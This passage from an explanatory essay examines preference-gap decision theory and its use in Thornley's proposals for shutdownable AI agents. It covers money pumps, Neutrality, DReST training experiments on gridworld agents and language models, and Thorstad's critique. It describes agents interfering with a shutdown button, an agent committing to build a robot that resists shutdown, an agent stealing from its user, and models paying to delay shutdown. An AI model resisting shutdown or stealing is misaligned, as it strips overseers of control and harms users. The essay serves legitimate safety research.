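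Bouacida also points out a problem with several earlier experiments, in which subjects had to pay to postpone a choice or leave it to chance. Someone who is indifferent has no reason to pay and will just pick something, so these designs measure indifference poorly. For the same reason, they are better suited to finding gaps, although a person might also pay to postpone a choice to learn more about the options. Together, the two results suggest that how often people have gaps depends heavily on what they are choosing between.

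### Does Thornley's agent behave as if its preferences were complete?

An agent that follows Thornley's policy will not take A- after giving up A for B, so it acts as though it preferred B to A-. Several critics concluded that the policy completes the agent's preferences as the agent makes choices. One argued that decision theory concerns only external behavior, so it makes no difference whether an agent starts with complete preferences or completes them along the way.

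Thornley accepts part of this. He thinks the agent's preferences become functionally complete when, and only when, the agent has turned down, for every pair of options with a preference gap between them, something it strictly prefers to at least one of the two. This might take a very long time, or never happen.

The careers example shows how demanding the condition is. Turning down A closes the gap between A- and B, but not the one between A and B, because A is not worse than itself. To close that gap, the agent would have to turn down something better than A or B, such as A+. That would still leave a gap between A+ and a music career at (11, 0). If better offers can always come along, no finite number of refusals will close every gap. If A and B are the best careers there are, no refusal can close the gap between them.

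Thornley also replies that if only external behavior matters, we can describe any behavior as maximizing some utility function. Suppose someone pays a dollar to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, another to swap strawberry for chocolate, and a third to swap chocolate for vanilla. We could say that they most prefer the whole history in which they make those three payments. To rule anything out, we need to say what the agent's preferences are about. Once we fix the outcomes as A, B and A+, the test with the sweetened option can reveal a preference gap.

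A critic answered that a utility function over whole histories would be absurdly long, and that this shows how poorly the theory fits such an agent. But this supports Thornley's position. If a few preferences and some gaps describe an agent simply, while its utility function would have to be very complicated, the simpler description is presumably better.

The objection has more force against an agent that plans everything in advance. Suppose the love-and-money agent judges lotteries by their expected scores, can toss coins to choose between plans, and rejects any plan that another one beats on both weightings. A standard result then implies that every plan it may choose has the highest expected score, or ties for it, on some weight for love between 0.4 and 0.6. An observer could therefore describe everything the agent does in one decision tree as maximizing a single, complete ranking. For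 example, the agent will not teach music, because an even lottery between accountancy and music beats teaching on both weightings. No weight in that range makes teaching the best of the three careers either, since it always scores 4.5 and one of the other two always scores at least 5.

The observer often could not know which weight to use until the agent had chosen, and the same weight might not fit the next tree. Suppose the agent faces three separate decisions that it did not plan together. It chooses A over B in the first, B over A in the second, and B over A+ in the third. Thornley's policy allows all three choices, since the agent never takes anything worse than an option it has turned down. The first two choices fit a single weight only if love and money count equally, but with that weight A+ scores 5.5 and B scores 5, so the agent should have taken A+ in the third.

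## The pump against an AI agent with no preference about when it is shut down

Thornley wants to build preference gaps into AI agents, which gives him a practical reason to defend them. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), he asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they must give something up to do so. Roughly, an agent that prefers what it expects to get if the button stays unpressed will try to keep it unpressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed.

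In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes an agent with no preference about when it is shut down. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, a paperclip-making agent of this kind would prefer five paperclips to four if shutdown came on Friday in both cases. It would have a preference gap between either of these outcomes and any number of paperclips with shutdown on Sunday.

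Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random. His agent therefore resembles the agent in the earlier pumps that tosses a coin, not the one that keeps what it has.

### Trading a shutdown date back and forth

Suppose the agent writes reports, and its operators plan to shut it down this Friday.

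| Option | Shutdown | Reports written |
|---|---|---|
| A | This Friday | 10 |
| B | Next Friday | 10 |
| A- | This Friday | 9 |

On Monday, at node 1, the agent can keep A or trade it for B. If it trades, then on Wednesday, at node 2, it can keep B or trade it for A-. The second offer has to come before this Friday, because an agent still running on Saturday can no longer choose the early shutdown date. As with the careers, the agent prefers A to A- and has a preference gap between B and each of them, so an agent that chooses by coin toss at each node ends with A- a quarter of the time.

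These gaps are much wider than the careers agent's. That agent would refuse to go back to accountancy once the money score fell below 6⅔. Thornley's agent has no such limit, because no improvement or worsening, however large, makes it prefer one shutdown time to another. On Wednesday it could be offered shutdown this Friday with no reports, so it can lose all ten reports in one cycle. The coin-tosser would lose two and a half per cycle on average.

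The precaution pump also causes a larger loss here. Suppose the four offers in exchange for A are this Friday with one report, this Friday with none, next Friday with ten, and next Friday with nine. By Gustafsson's reasoning, the agent must accept the first offer and give up nine reports. In the careers example, losing nine units took ninety rounds at a tenth of a unit each.

If the reports are for a user, the user bears the loss, but people may not mind if an agent that has come to care only about paperclips makes fewer of them. Either way, the souring threatens the agent's usefulness and not the operators' ability to shut it down, since A and A- both end this Friday. The first trade is more worrying for safety, because someone who wanted the agent to run longer could offer it B and stop there, and the coin-tossing agent would accept half the time.

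### Would the agent fill its gaps?

A capable agent might foresee such losses and complete its preferences to prevent them. Suppose it came to care only about the number of reports. It would then refuse to trade B for A-, but it would also prefer eleven reports by next Friday to ten by this Friday. It would have a reason to delay shutdown whenever more time meant more reports, which is the problem the gaps were supposed to solve.

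Thornley replies that the agent can keep its preference gaps and avoid the losses by making a plan and sticking to it, for instance by following his policy about options already turned down. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, but even if he is right, a developer needs only an agent that can stick to a plan, and training might produce one. This reply avoids the dispute about Decision-Tree Separability, but it depends on what training can achieve.

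The policy is also awkward for this agent because, once it has given up A, it will always keep B at node 2 and so choose the later shutdown. On Thornley's behavioral definition, that looks like a preference for shutting down later, at least at that node. Having given up A, the agent would keep B even if B came with one report instead of ten, although it could have shut down this Friday with nine. Likewise, an agent that has turned down a good late option will always choose the early date over a worse late one.

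### When the shutdown date is uncertain

Both the pump and this consequence of the policy assume that the agent is certain when it would be shut down under each option. Thornley argues that a competent agent would never be certain of this, because if it gave some shutdown date a probability of zero, no later evidence could change its mind. In deployment, every option is therefore a lottery over the same possible dates, with different probabilities.

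Thornley then adds the principle that, in such lotteries, an agent that lacks a preference between several results will not pay to shift probability from one to another. For example, if a wheel decides which flavor of ice cream you get and you have no preference among the flavors, you would not pay the server a dollar to make one of them more likely. Applied to shutdown dates, this principle gives a condition he calls Neutrality: if one option is at least as good as another given each possible date, and better given at least one, the agent chooses it, however likely the dates are.

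The pump fails against an agent that satisfies Neutrality, as a small change to the example shows.

| Option | Chance of shutdown this Friday | Reports if this Friday | Reports if next Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 10 | 10 |
| B | 1% | 10 | 10 |
| A- | 99% | 9 | 9 |

B is better than A- on either date, so the agent refuses the second trade. It would also refuse to give up a report to get from A to B, so it will not accept a loss to delay shutdown. It might accept a delay that involves no loss, but Thornley thinks that resisting shutdown almost always takes resources the agent could have used for its task.

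The argument depends heavily on this principle. When the dates are certain, the gap between A- and B remains even if every report is lost, but with a one-in-a-million chance of the other date, losing a single report closes it. Anyone who thought that precaution closed gaps too easily in Gustafsson's pumps may object to this principle for the same reason. Thornley can answer that he is predicting how trained agents will behave, and that training would discourage an agent from spending its user's money to shift the odds between results the user values equally.

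Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent's preferences over the lotteries it faces in deployment are complete. The preference gaps that training instills affect how the agent compares these lotteries, but there are no gaps between the lotteries themselves that a money pump could exploit.

However, the agent still violates Independence. Thornley gives an example with two options:

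- X has an 80 percent chance of early shutdown. It yields 1 unit if shutdown is early and 6 if it is late.
- Y has a 20 percent chance of early shutdown. It yields 1 unit if shutdown is early and 5 if it is late.

The agent prefers X, because X is as good as Y if shutdown is early and better if it is late. Suppose the agent gets its choice only if a coin lands heads, and tails means late shutdown with 1 unit. Given late shutdown, its expected output is about 1.8 units if it chose X and 2.8 if it chose Y, because Y makes it more likely that a late shutdown comes with a good result. So the agent prefers Y before the toss but switches to X after heads.

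This matters because Gustafsson's money pump for Independence assumes Completeness, which the agent now satisfies in deployment. It also bears on shutdown, not only on output, because before the toss the agent has a reason to commit itself to Y, perhaps by building a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands heads. Thornley expects such commitments to be rare because they use up resources. He also expects the least resource-intensive way of making them to be in the open, where people could notice and shut the agent down.

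### Evidence from trained agents

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues (2025) trained simple agents to move around gridworlds, small maps divided into squares. Each agent plays the same map repeatedly, and the reward function, called DReST, gives less reward when the agent repeats an earlier choice of how long to run before shutdown. Since the agent cannot observe or remember its earlier choices, it does best by choosing a length at random and then performing as well as it can for that length, which the agents learned to do.

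*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. The gridworld agents collected coins on maps, each with a button for delaying shutdown. The experimenters scored randomness from 0, for always choosing the same length, to 1, for choosing two lengths equally often. On new maps, two versions of the DReST agent scored 0.75 and 0.77, about what a steady 78–22 split would give, while agents with a conventional reward scored 0. The DReST agents also collected more of the coins available for their chosen length, 74 percent compared with 67 and 64 percent for the conventional agents.

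In October 2026, Cullen and colleagues reported new language-model experiments, which they ran because the order of the options had partly caused their earlier results. They trained four models on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt described a task and let the model choose when to shut down, and most also let it choose how good its work would be. On 500 new prompts, the DReST models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for randomness, compared with at most 0.06 for conventionally trained models. The DReST models almost always chose the better work available for their shutdown time.

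A second test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to make late shutdown more likely when the date was uncertain. In one prompt, a model could raise the chance of late shutdown from 35 to 75 percent if it accepted a score two points lower on either date. The trade would raise its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximized expected score would accept it, and one that satisfied Neutrality would not. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each model accepted the trade, with separate results for prompts where the trade brought only a small gain.

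| Model | Conventional training | DReST | Conventional, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

The training prompts included no uncertain dates, so the lower rates suggest that what the models learned carries over to some extent. The two rates below 50 percent are also hard to explain by added randomness alone. But a fully neutral model would never pay, and on the main test all four still paid in at least about two-thirds of their answers. Neutrality protects the agent from the single-souring pump when dates are uncertain, and these models are only partly neutral.

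None of these experiments tested a sequence of trades like the pump. Each prompt involved a single choice. In the gridworlds, the button disappeared once an agent had pressed it, and nobody then offered the agent its earlier shutdown date back for fewer coins.

The training may even encourage the second trade. In 299 of the prompts, the model was offered one piece of work for each shutdown time, and DReST measured each score against the best available for that time. So if the early option was worth 9 and the late one 10, the model earned the most reward by choosing between them at random. Choosing at random is how an agent at node 2 comes to accept A-. To avoid this, a model would have to take account of an offer it had refused earlier, and no one has yet shown that DReST models do.

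### Thorstad on the theorem and the cost

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists six assumptions behind Thornley's theorem that an agent with a preference about the button will act on it. The first, Menu-Independence, rules out preferences that vary with the options on offer. Thorstad mentions that Sen and others have questioned such principles but does not challenge this one.

Thornley's policy conflicts with Menu-Independence only if options the agent has already refused count as part of the option set. If they do, he relies on Menu-Independence to show that shutdown is a problem and abandons it to answer the money pump. He can consistently do both, because the theorem describes agents that his proposal is meant to replace. But this weakens the theorem as a forecast, because if capable agents can easily learn to let past offers affect their choices, one cannot simply assume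 that their preferences will be menu-independent.

Thorstad himself objects to a different assumption, that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button. An agent that cared about what people want would mind defying a request to shut down. It might also take the request as a sign that continuing would do harm. If such agents are feasible, there may be an easier way than preference gaps to keep agents from resisting shutdown.

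Thorstad thinks the result is a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. A gridworld agent that chooses the length of its run at random will often stop early when it could have delayed shutdown and collected more coins. The number of coins it misses can grow without limit as the longer run offers more. If it chooses between two lengths equally often, it still gets on average at least half of what the better one offers, but with more lengths the share can be smaller.

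In deployment, where the shutdown date is uncertain, the agent's lack of preference causes a different problem. Thornley argues that his agent could still make long-term investments, but he admits that the agent would be reckless. In his example, an agent working for a user can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if it keeps running. It has a 99 percent chance of continuing if it works honestly and a 1 percent chance if it steals. The agent steals, because stealing leaves it a dollar ahead whether or not it shuts down early. The user's expected balance is then $3 instead of $100. Thornley replies that people could shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

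Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also allow for incomplete preferences, but they would handle shutdown by giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task could make up for ignoring it. Such a ranking can be complete, which would leave no preference gap for the single-souring pump to exploit, but it violates Continuity.
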